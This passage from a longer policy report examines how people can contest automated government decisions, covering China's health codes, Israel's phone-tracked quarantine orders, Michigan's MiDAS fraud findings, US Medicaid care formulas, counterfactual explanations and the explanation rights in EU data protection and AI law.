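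The remedy was fast, since Qiangzi lost less than a day of a possible fourteen, but it was poor in every other way. Because nobody gave him a reason, he could not find out which record had been wrong or whether anybody had corrected it, so the same fault could have turned his code red again the next week. He also could not warn others who might have the same problem.

The weak appeals process also made the data less accurate. A law student who had had a sore throat and cough for months told Liu she had denied having symptoms because she doubted the system could tell a chronic complaint from Covid-19. If she had trusted somebody to correct a mistaken red code, she would have had less reason to lie. Others made up answers because they were tired of filling in the same form for each city.

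Liu's evidence cannot show how common such errors were. Between 30 April and 30 June 2020, Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 people, whom they found through personal connections, earlier interviewees and social media. Their average age was 29, and all but one had received only green codes before the interview. The sample therefore probably misses most of the people with the worst experiences, along with those who had no smartphone. The interviews also predate the stricter controls of 2021 and 2022, when many services required a recent negative test as well as a green code.

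Some harms happen too fast for an appeal to prevent them. Shen and Wang describe a woman in Xi'an who miscarried after a hospital refused to admit her promptly because her test result had expired. A helpline that answered overnight would have been too slow. She needed someone at the hospital door with the authority to ignore the rule, and Chinese law already required hospitals to treat critically ill patients immediately. Shen and Wang call for published rules, an accessible way to appeal and legal remedies for people given a wrong code.

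### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Many depositors planned to protest on 13 June in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Their health codes turned red as they arrived, or while they were still planning the journey. They complained on social media, and two days later Caixin, a national business publication, discussed the case in *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022).

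The city's disciplinary authorities reported on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue code after reaching the city. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that somebody sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Some relatives' codes also turned red. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one depositor said that the codes of four family members registered in her household had turned red with hers, and that all five went green on 14 June, the day the story received intensive press coverage.

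The order came from Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. They had two other officials and a manager at the city's data company carry it out. Feng lost his party and government posts, and Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion. The other three received demerits, which are formal marks on their records, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. A Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that the punishments were party discipline, and that any legal liability would need a further investigation. In July Sixth Tone reported that depositors were still getting red codes.

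Correcting data errors on appeal could not have solved this, since the depositors' records were not the problem. Their codes were red because the people in charge of the software wanted them red. An objection passed up from a helpline would probably have reached the same command centre or the same data company. Henan already had regulations on changing codes, but the five broke them.

Two controls might have helped the depositors. The software could have blocked any manual change that did not cite a test result, an infected contact or a place with an outbreak, and logged who made each change. An outside body could also have searched regularly for red codes without such a record. That search would have found well over a thousand people who had little in common except their banks. Without these controls, the depositors had to rely on publicity, which worked because there were many of them and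 their story was striking. One person whom an official wanted to keep at home would have been much less likely to be believed.

### Israel's phone-tracked quarantine

In March 2020 Israel's government turned to the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet) to trace the contacts of Covid-19 patients. The agency had been collecting phone records for counterterrorism for nearly two decades, but the public learned of the database only that month (Cahane, 2021, *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*). The Health Ministry sent the agency the details of each new patient. The agency searched two weeks of location data for phones that had been within two metres of the patient's for at least 15 minutes, and returned a list of their owners. The ministry then texted those people an order to isolate for up to 14 days from the contact, a period it later shortened.

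The ministry never had direct access to the tracking system, which protected privacy but meant that it could not see the evidence for the orders it issued. A law passed in July 2020 allowed recipients to ask for a fresh check of the data, and the ministry could send the case back to the agency. If the ministry rejected the objection, it had to give reasons within 24 hours. The person had to stay isolated until a decision came.

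The mistakes had several causes. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that phone location could not reliably separate people in different flats or on different floors of the same building. The state auditor later told the ministry to check at every test that patients gave the number of the phone they had been carrying, which suggests that some had not. More than 30,000 people received the message over one July weekend. Some recipients sued the state, fearing lost earnings. Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) reported that they included a man who said he had been asleep at home at the time of the supposed contact and a person who lived in London.

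Israel's State Comptroller, the state auditor, reported in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* that by 3 August 2020 the security service had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719, or about 3.5 per cent, later tested positive. The service replied that the figure had since risen to 4.6 per cent. Among contacts whom interviewers found by questioning patients, about 24 per cent tested positive.

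On these numbers, the ministry isolated about 28 people for every infected person the agency found, compared with about four for every one found through interviews. The tracking still found almost 30 per cent of all patients confirmed in the period. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, one of the groups that went to court, put the share at only a fifth and said the tracking had sent nearly 600,000 people into quarantine. Interviewers would have found some of the same patients, so neither percentage shows how much the tracking added. The chair of the parliamentary committee overseeing the tracking therefore asked for the share of patients whom only the agency had found.

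The auditor also advised the ministry to reword the text messages so that they described the location findings more precisely. The date of the supposed contact is all that a person who was abroad that day needs to object, but someone in a block of flats needs to know that the system may have recorded a neighbour upstairs as a person in the same room.

### Three ways to count the mistakes

The ministry was entitled to isolate people who had been close to a patient, and most such people don't catch the virus, so the 3.5 per cent does not mean that more than 96 per cent of the orders were wrongful. An order was wrongful if the person had not been exposed, whatever their later test result. No official figure measures exposure directly, so an estimate has to come from test results and appeals, which are misleading in different ways.

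Test results give one estimate of how many of the agency's contacts had truly been exposed. If exposed people tested positive 24 per cent of the time, as the interview contacts did, and everyone else almost never did, a 4.6 per cent positive rate would mean that only about 19 per cent of the agency's contacts had been exposed. But about half of the interview contacts lived with the patient, and household members catch the virus much more often than colleagues or strangers. If the rate for exposed non-relatives were 10 per cent, the exposed share would be 46 per cent. For the second period of tracking, the ministry adjusted for family members and duplicates and got a positive rate of 7.3 per cent, which on the same assumption would put the exposed share at 73 per cent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the positive rate among exposed non-relatives, which nobody measured. Counting infected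 people who never took a test would raise all these rates.

Israel's Supreme Court, in *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), cited figures given to a parliamentary committee in February 2021. According to those figures, more than half of the people who received a message had objected, and about two-thirds of those who objected had succeeded. At least a third of all orders were therefore overturned on appeal. Verfassungsblog puts the share of unjustified messages at about 40 per cent, which is consistent with these figures if about 60 per cent of recipients objected.

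A third is probably too low an estimate of wrongful orders, because some wrongly isolated people did not object or could not prove where they had been. It could also be too high, if reviewers under pressure accepted plausible stories they could not check. The high rate of objections suggests that people were confident of their case. They could check the date in the order against their own memory, and they were losing days of work.

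Neither measure captures failures to issue an order, because people don't object to orders they never received. Early in 2021, a technical fault left around 65,000 unvaccinated people who should have been in quarantine without an order, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won’t cooperate*.

Press reports gave a much larger total. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* reported that the High Court said "on Sunday" that about 400,000 people had been wrongly quarantined. The number probably comes from a remark in the courtroom, because the court held a hearing on Sunday 17 January 2021 and published its judgment on Monday 1 March. In the judgment, the court's deputy president, Hanan Melcer, wrote of tens of thousands of people in needless isolation and referred to Justice Isaac Amit's opinion for the details.

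Melcer's figure looks low, unless he meant only people whose orders nobody had corrected. A third of the contacts located by August 2020 alone would be about 165,000. Somebody could have arrived at the 400,000 by taking 40 per cent of a million messages. The number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

### What an appeal can save in fourteen days

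Even an accurate appeal loses its value quickly when the order is temporary. If a reviewer cancels a 14-day order on day 10, the person gets back four days. In Israel the 14 days ran from the contact with the patient, so some of them had already passed when the text message arrived. The saving is

days saved = length of the order − days gone when the notice arrives − days taken to decide

If the message comes on day 4, a decision within 24 hours saves nine days of quarantine and a decision after a week saves three. A decision after ten days saves none, though it might still be useful as evidence in a claim for lost wages.

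Speed can therefore matter more than thoroughness. Suppose a quick review takes a day and catches 85 per cent of wrongful orders, while a careful one takes five days and catches 95 per cent. If a wrongly isolated person has ten days left in isolation, the quick review saves them 7.7 days on average and the careful one 4.8. For a stopped pension, which may stay stopped for years, the careful review would be much better. The main argument against the quick review is that it may also release more people who really were exposed. How much that matters depends on how many of them are infected.

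Courts are too slow to help a person under a 14-day quarantine order. Israel's Supreme Court received the petition against phone tracking on 24 September 2020 and ruled 158 days later, enough time for eleven such orders in a row.

### Remedies that fit a short order

| Remedy | Whom it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to the data | People who were not near the patient | Each day of review uses up a day of the order |
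| Release after a negative test | Everyone who is not infected | A test taken too early misses infections |
| Automatic release if the agency misses its deadline | People waiting in a queue | Some of them will be infected |
| Staffed phone line with power to cancel | People with simple proof, such as a passport stamp | Demand peaks when infections do |
| Expiry date | Everyone, including people who never object | Governments can renew the measure |

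Releasing people after a negative test avoids having to establish who stood near whom. An objection to the location data helps only people who were not exposed, while a test also helps the much larger group who were exposed but not infected. The State Attorney's Office put the time from exposure to illness at 2 to 14 days, so a negative result on the first day proves little, and officials have to choose a later day on which the remaining risk is acceptable.

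Testing capacity was probably not the obstacle in Israel. In one week of December 2020 the country averaged about 2,700 new patients and 74,600 tests a day. At the summer's average of 11 to 12 contacts per patient, testing every contact once would have used about two-fifths of those tests. The government told the court that by then demand, not supply, limited the number of tests.

Under Israel's 24-hour rule, people had to stay isolated until they got an answer, so a late decision burdened the person waiting and not the ministry. Automatically releasing people when a decision was late would reverse that. Among 1,000 phone-tracked contacts, about 46 would later test positive, and the number is probably smaller among those who object, since they tend to have better grounds. Among 1,000 contacts found by interview, about 240 would. An agency could therefore reasonably release people automatically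 when the only evidence is a phone signal, perhaps requiring a test as they leave, and keep people isolated until a decision when a patient has named them.

A phone line needs enough staff for the worst week. If half of the people who got a message on that July weekend had objected and each case had taken ten minutes, the ministry would have needed 2,500 hours of staff time. Finishing within a day would have required more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff also need the power to cancel an order, which the helpline worker in Tianjin did not have.

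If the agency tracked the wrong phone for a patient, every order based on that phone is wrong. Systemic correction would mean cancelling the other ten or so orders as soon as one successful objection reveals the mistake. Similarly, the auditor advised the agency to study objections to find faults in its location tools.

Expiry dates protect even people who never object, but Israel's experience shows how easily they can fail. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), its first ruling on the government's use of the agency for tracking, the Supreme Court required legislation if the tracking was to continue. Parliament passed a six-month law that limited each government authorisation to 21 days. The government issued twelve in a row, so the tracking never stopped. Then parliament dissolved because it had not passed a budget, and a constitutional rule meant to prevent gaps in legislation automatically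 extended the law from January to July 2021.

By then even the agency wanted to track fewer people. In December 2020 its deputy head proposed that, after a further period of full use, it should routinely track only patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers. Above 3,000 new cases a day it would add patients whom interviewers had not reached within a day, and above 4,000 it would track everybody. Unlike a fixed date, a scale of this kind can reduce the measure as the emergency fades, without anybody having to decide to end it.

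On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court left the law in force by six votes to one but restricted its use, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. From 14 March the agency could track only the contacts of patients who did not cooperate with interviewers or reported no contacts, and the government had to publish measurable criteria for using it. Esther Hayut, the court's president, pointed to the larger number of interviewers, the millions of vaccinations and the privacy regulator's repeated advice to cut back. She also cited the rate of successful objections as a sign that the tracking had become less useful.

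The objections thus also served as evidence about the whole system, though only because somebody had counted them and told parliament. The Health Ministry had to report to a parliamentary committee every week, but Hayut complained that the figures on the tracking's effectiveness were presented differently from one document to the next, which made trends hard to see. An agency running such a system should report the same few numbers each week, including orders issued, objections received, the share of objections accepted and the hours taken to decide them.

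## Notices and explanations a person can act on

Israel's quarantine messages gave the date of the supposed contact, and more than half of the recipients objected. Between 2013 and 2015 the US state of Michigan accused almost 50,000 unemployed people of fraud, mostly without first telling them what it suspected. Based on figures in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), only about 7 per cent of the cases went to appeal. People can't dispute a fact they haven't been told, though the comparison is rough because someone confined at home knows at once that something has happened.

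Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the other nine weeks. Her employer reports only the total for the quarter. The agency divides it by 13, concludes that she earned $400 every week, and suspects her of hiding wages while claiming. Michigan really did estimate earnings this way. A notice that let her answer would cover seven points:

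| Point | Example wording | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "We think we overpaid you $2,700 for nine weeks. We have not decided whether you misled us." | Dispute the debt, the accusation or both |
| The rule | "You must report your earnings for each week you claim." | Reply that she did |
| The data and their source | "Your employer reported paying you $5,200 from January to March. We divided this by 13 weeks." | See the mistake |
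| What would change the result | "A payslip or an employer's letter showing which weeks you worked." | Look for the right document |
| The deadline | "Reply by 12 May. We accept late replies if you have a good reason." | Plan, and still try if she is late |
| The route | "Reply online, by post or by phone. If we decide against you, you can ask for a hearing before a judge." | Choose a method she can use |
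| What happens meanwhile | "We will not collect any money while we consider your reply." | Dispute the debt without paying it first |

The data matter most here because she knows which weeks she worked and the agency doesn't. She can spot the error as soon as she reads how the agency calculated the $400. All seven points fit on one page, unlike HMRC's 14-page Child Benefit letter.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

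The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had hired FAST Enterprises to build it and CSG Government Solutions to manage the project. The fullest description is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five of the accused. MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had written, and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", Judge David Lawson remarked.

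The program compared claims with employers' records and flagged any discrepancy. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire that began, "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." The form did not state what the question was. It included a warning that the agency would decide on the "available information" if the claimant did not reply, but no description of that information and no mention that the logic trees treated silence as deliberate fraud. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used paper.

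Answering could be just as dangerous, because the form was multiple choice and some answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also denied having meant to mislead anybody. According to a claimants' lawyer cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, the state's auditor in April 2016 criticised fraud findings that rested on innocuous answers, such as having applied for benefits because of needing the money. The article adds that the agency accepted the audit's findings.

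The questionnaire was worse than the one it replaced. CSG had advised the agency to make clear that the form concerned fraud, say that the employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, and state the sums at stake. The agency did none of this, and it dropped factual details from the old form. Some of CSG's other advice was less protective of claimants. It thought staff were too reluctant to find fraud and suggested offering fewer answers that would clear people, such as having made a mistake. But CSG also recommended that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions, and the agency let the program issue them by itself.

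After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent three documents. The first gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid. The second, with the same title and form number, read: "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits." The third demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first of the five plaintiffs, faced a debt of $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal late for good cause. If nobody appealed, the system demanded payment and then took tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took a share of the person's wages.

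### Messages to abandoned accounts

Many of the accused had stopped claiming long before the agency wrote to them. Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013, and the agency decided in July 2014 that he had been ineligible. He did not respond because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had no reason to open once his benefits ended (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015. It first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered, decided in his favour and returned the money.

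Sending notices on paper did not solve the problem. The agency mailed Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire and fraud findings to an address that she said she had left, and several later letters came back as undeliverable. It still took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. She admitted that she should have kept her address up to date and that she had reported her wages wrongly, though by mistake. The agency had a fair point about the address, but a returned letter is a sign that the person probably doesn't know about the accusation. The software should at least pause the appeal period and start a search for a current address.

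Delivering a notice may not be enough either. Somebody opened Cahoo's online account 22 times in the year between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. Cahoo testified that she had probably seen the documents but might not have read them. A heading that mentioned fraud and a five-figure penalty would presumably have caught her attention.

On the last of the seven points, what happens in the meantime, the agency failed even people who did everything right. It told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He objected on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its decision "null and void", and it later returned everything it had taken.

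### What the 93 per cent measured

In December 2016 Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system's fraud findings had been wrong 93 per cent of the time. The state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone. By the end of its review in August 2017, the agency had reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44 per cent of another 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. Overall, it reversed about 70 per cent of these findings, none of which had been appealed. If the first 22,427 cases were among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

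Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. For them, the accusation and the penalty were wrong. The 93 per cent figure therefore overstates how often the data match was wrong, but it fairly measures how badly the system judged intent, which its programming could not assess.

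The reasons for the reversals show which errors better notices could have prevented. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) broke down 6,872 reversals among the cases that staff had handled. In 72 per cent, the fraud finding had come from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Claimants with a payslip could have refuted many of these findings if they had known how the agency calculated their earnings. In another 15 per cent, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, which is what the questionnaire was supposed to do.

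### What the Michigan courts decided

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A settlement in another federal case confirmed the change in February 2017, and the state legislature prohibited fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

In 2021, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that the questionnaires fell far short of American law, which requires a notice to describe the alleged misconduct "with particularity". The agency's officials argued that the plaintiffs had testified that nothing in the forms confused them. Lawson answered that they had understood the words without knowing why the agency suspected them. He thought the state could easily have added a basic reason by rewording a template. He considered the notice explaining the overpayment adequate, but it came after the decision.

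In 2023, an appeals court disagreed about the timing. None of the four remaining plaintiffs had been receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and the state took their money months or years later. The judges therefore held that the notices and the chance to appeal had come before any loss of property, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. No earlier case clearly prohibited such a procedure, so the two supervisors still in the lawsuit were immune. The court did not decide whether the forms were unconstitutional, and the claims against FAST and CSG continued.

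The disagreement is about whether the harm starts with the accusation or with the seizure. The appeals court's answer formally gives people more time, but someone who hasn't read the notice can't use that time. An agency that wants its notices to work should therefore send another one by a different method before the first seizure, repeating the reasons and how to file a late appeal.

In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. By then the courts had limited the case to people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015. Of 8,205 eligible people, 3,206 filed a claim (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*). Michigan later had to set up a $55 million fund over pandemic benefits because the agency had demanded repayment before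 determining whether people's protests were on time (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024).

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Two other American states used formulas to decide how much care disabled people received through Medicaid. Idaho gave each adult with developmental disabilities an annual budget. In July 2011 it changed the formula, and many people's budgets fell. Their notices gave the new amount but did not explain why it was lower, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015).

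A class of recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court stopped the cuts until it had approved the state's notices and the state had let the plaintiffs copy documents used to calculate their budgets. The state then proposed a notice that said the budget was based on an inventory of the person's needs. The court rejected it because, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Summary Judgment Decision* later summarised, a reader could hardly tell why the budget had fallen and so could not challenge the cut effectively. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015.

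Idaho had also refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represented the recipients. The court made the state publish it. In March 2016 the judge held that the state was arbitrarily depriving people of their property, and ordered substantial new safeguards. Better notices would have helped people contest their own budgets, but they needed the underlying documents to challenge the formula itself.

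For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help with daily living a disabled person received, commonly up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with software that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued said their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state made the change because CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, had approved the care programme on the understanding that an objective tool would set the hours.

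In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas formula, which covered about 8,000 people, because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. His ruling was not based on the letters that individuals received. CMS then told the state that it could not go back to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department reissued the formula under an emergency rule, and in 2019 the state's highest court held by five votes to two that this complied with Griffen's order. Public notice gave people a rule they could dispute, but it did not restore their hours or explain to any of them why they were placed in a particular tier.

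### Three kinds of explanation

An agency can explain how its system works in general, why a particular case came out as it did, or what would have changed the result. The simplified budget formula below, with invented figures, shows how they differ. Suppose a state used to calculate a person's care budget as

$15,000 + $2,000 × need points + $6,000 if the person lives alone

and then lowers the first figure to $9,000. Someone with 10 need points who lives with their parents sees their budget fall from $35,000 to $29,000.

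A general explanation gives the old and new formulas. Advocates and journalists can use it to examine the policy, but the person affected also needs to know what the state has recorded about them. A case explanation would read: "Your needs score is still 10 and you still live with your parents. Your budget fell because we lowered the basic amount by $6,000." The person can then see that the cut didn't come from a change in their recorded needs, although they can still check whether the score is right.

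A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change in the recorded facts that would have produced the desired outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Finding the change only requires running the program on altered facts, so an agency can do it even when the program is too complex to describe or the agency wants to keep the code secret.

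In the example, "your budget would have stayed at $35,000 if you had scored 13 points" is a counterfactual. If the assessor forgot to record the person's epilepsy, and epilepsy is worth three points, the person can tell from this statement that the omission cost them $6,000.

But "your budget would have stayed the same if you lived alone" is equally true, and useless to someone who cannot live alone. Even a short form has many such combinations, and which change is "smallest" depends on how one compares a point of need with a change of address. The agency makes that choice and could make it badly or to its own advantage. Both statements also omit the real cause of the cut, the state's decision to lower the basic amount. A counterfactual holds the rule fixed and varies the person, so it cannot show that the rule is wrong. In Michigan, "we would not have found fraud if you had replied within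 10 days" would have been accurate but unhelpful.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far such explanations help people contest a decision. It quotes Wachter and her co-authors, who thought that information about the key variables would help, and cites a 2024 argument by Taylor that explanations of algorithms can miss what really made the difference. Part of the problem is that counterfactuals serve two purposes. Someone refused a loan may want to know what to change before applying again, whereas someone appealing wants to know which recorded fact, if wrong, would reverse the decision. For an appeal, an agency should vary only facts that it might have recorded wrongly, list every one that would change the result by itself, and say where each came from. It should also run the case through last year's rule, which would have immediately exposed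 the lower basic amount.

### Whether explanations help people object

Experiments have mostly measured how people feel about explanations. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they got clear, individual reasons, whether a human or a machine had made it. That may be bad for appeals, because some people who would otherwise have objected to a wrong decision will accept it if a plausible reason makes it feel fair.

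*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) used six invented scenarios to study how laypeople judge different styles of explanation. In one, a bank refused a woman a loan, citing her credit score and financial history, but she wanted to know whether her age or retirement had counted against her. No style suited everybody. The study examined how people rated the explanations, not whether they could use them to find a mistake.

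The newest experiment tested explanations on the people making the decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants decided on parole without help, with an AI system's advice, and with advice plus a statement about its bias. The researchers produced the bias statements with a random number generator. The paper reports that the statements made decisions fairer, but the experiment did not test whether a prisoner who read one would appeal, or whether an appeal would be justified.

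An agency could test its notices fairly cheaply before launch by giving volunteers invented case files with matching notices, half of them containing a planted error, and asking whether they would appeal. The overall appeal rate would be a poor measure, because a frightening letter might prompt more appeals whether or not the decision was wrong. Suppose one notice leads 10 per cent of volunteers with correct decisions to appeal and 12 per cent of those with wrong ones, while another leads to 15 and 45 per cent. The second produces more unfounded appeals, but it is much better at helping people recognise an error.

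### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

The usual argument for vague notices is that detailed ones would help fraudsters avoid detection. Its strength depends on who controls the data. In Michigan the wage figures came from employers, so a dishonest claimant who knew about the comparison couldn't alter them, and might have been less tempted to lie. Lawson concluded that the agency gained little, if anything, by withholding its grounds for suspicion. However, he was considering people already under suspicion, not what everyone else could learn from a public description of the checks.

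The argument is stronger when the decision depends on what people say about themselves. If a care formula awards points for needing help with dressing and the points are published, applicants can see which answer raises their score. But people who play down their difficulties out of pride can also see that the answer matters. A home visit by an assessor can catch exaggeration without keeping the formula secret from either group.

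Gaps in the data are the hardest thing to explain. A public description of HMRC's flight-only checks would have shown parents moving abroad that they could avoid detection by taking the ferry. But families who had come home by ferry needed the same fact to understand why HMRC thought they were still away. Until an agency can close such a gap, it can tell the people it flags which journey it has on record and what proof of return it accepts, without publishing everything its data misses. Some of those letters will end up on social media, but that does less harm than leaving thousands of eligible parents to guess why they were flagged.

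An agency can defend secrecy more easily when it is choosing whom to investigate. It need not publish the exact score that sends a file to an investigator, because nobody has lost anything at that point. If the same score stops someone's payment, that person needs to know the score and which facts produced it.

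## What the law lets an affected person demand

Michigan's claimants had to argue from the US Constitution because no general American statute entitles people to an explanation of an automated accusation. Data protection laws in the European Union, Britain and China contain such rights, and Canada gives instructions to its own departments. Many of these rights apply only if no human took part in the decision, so an agency can try to escape them by involving a person.

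### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's pension or raising a debt against them clearly has such an effect. A separate directive covers police work on crime.

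Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions if a contract with the person makes them necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Public agencies mostly need an authorising law, since a welfare claimant has no contract with the agency and can't freely refuse consent. For the contract and consent cases, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that an authorising law must guarantee at least the same things and require the agency to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. Decisions that use health data, as most disability benefit decisions do, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

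National laws authorising automated decisions vary. Germany permits a fully automated administrative act only where a law allows it and an official would have no discretion, which would exclude decisions like Australia's cancellations after April 2022. In France, a fully automated decision is void unless it states that an algorithm made it, and the agency must understand its system well enough to explain in detail how the system treated the person.

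SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. A bank refused somebody a loan, and SCHUFA declined to explain the applicant's score in full. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If it had ruled differently, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

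The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency therefore needs a legal basis before it launches a fully automated system.

### What an agency must explain, and trade secrets

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The main ruling on what this means is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

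An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her personal data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to see which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A counterfactual explanation of this kind can reveal an error in her data but not a flaw in the rule applied to it.

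The words "actually applied" matter because the information CK received suggested that she was creditworthy, although the check had rejected her. The CJEU required the company to explain the difference. A public agency under the same duty could not meet it just by describing its program's specification if the program did something else, as Civio suspected of BOSCO in Spain.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would reveal one. The CJEU rejected that general rule. A company that claims secrecy cannot refuse outright to answer. It must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

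An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the CJEU's judgment came more than five years later, too long a wait for someone whose rent money had stopped.

An American judge dealt with trade secrecy differently in 2017. Houston's school district was using a private company's secret formula to rate teachers, and relied on the ratings to dismiss some of them. The judge ruled that the teachers' constitutional claim could go to trial because they had no way to check their scores. If they won, he wrote, the right remedy would be to strike down the policy and let the company keep its formula secret. The district later settled. Under his approach, the agency that chose to buy a secret product bears the consequences of the secrecy, which it can avoid by requiring disclosure in the contract.

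### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system is not considered high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

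Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can demand an explanation if a public body or company bases a decision on the output of an AI system listed in the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as power grids, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls it the only right the AI Act gives affected people. They may also complain to a regulator, but this does not entitle them to reasons.

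The act covers fewer welfare systems than the annex suggests. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which probably rules out a plain data match such as HMRC's and perhaps a program such as BOSCO. However, the 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among their technologies, so the act is not limited to machine learning.

Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amending regulation had come into force six days earlier, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the delay was needed because technical standards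 and national regulators were not ready, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

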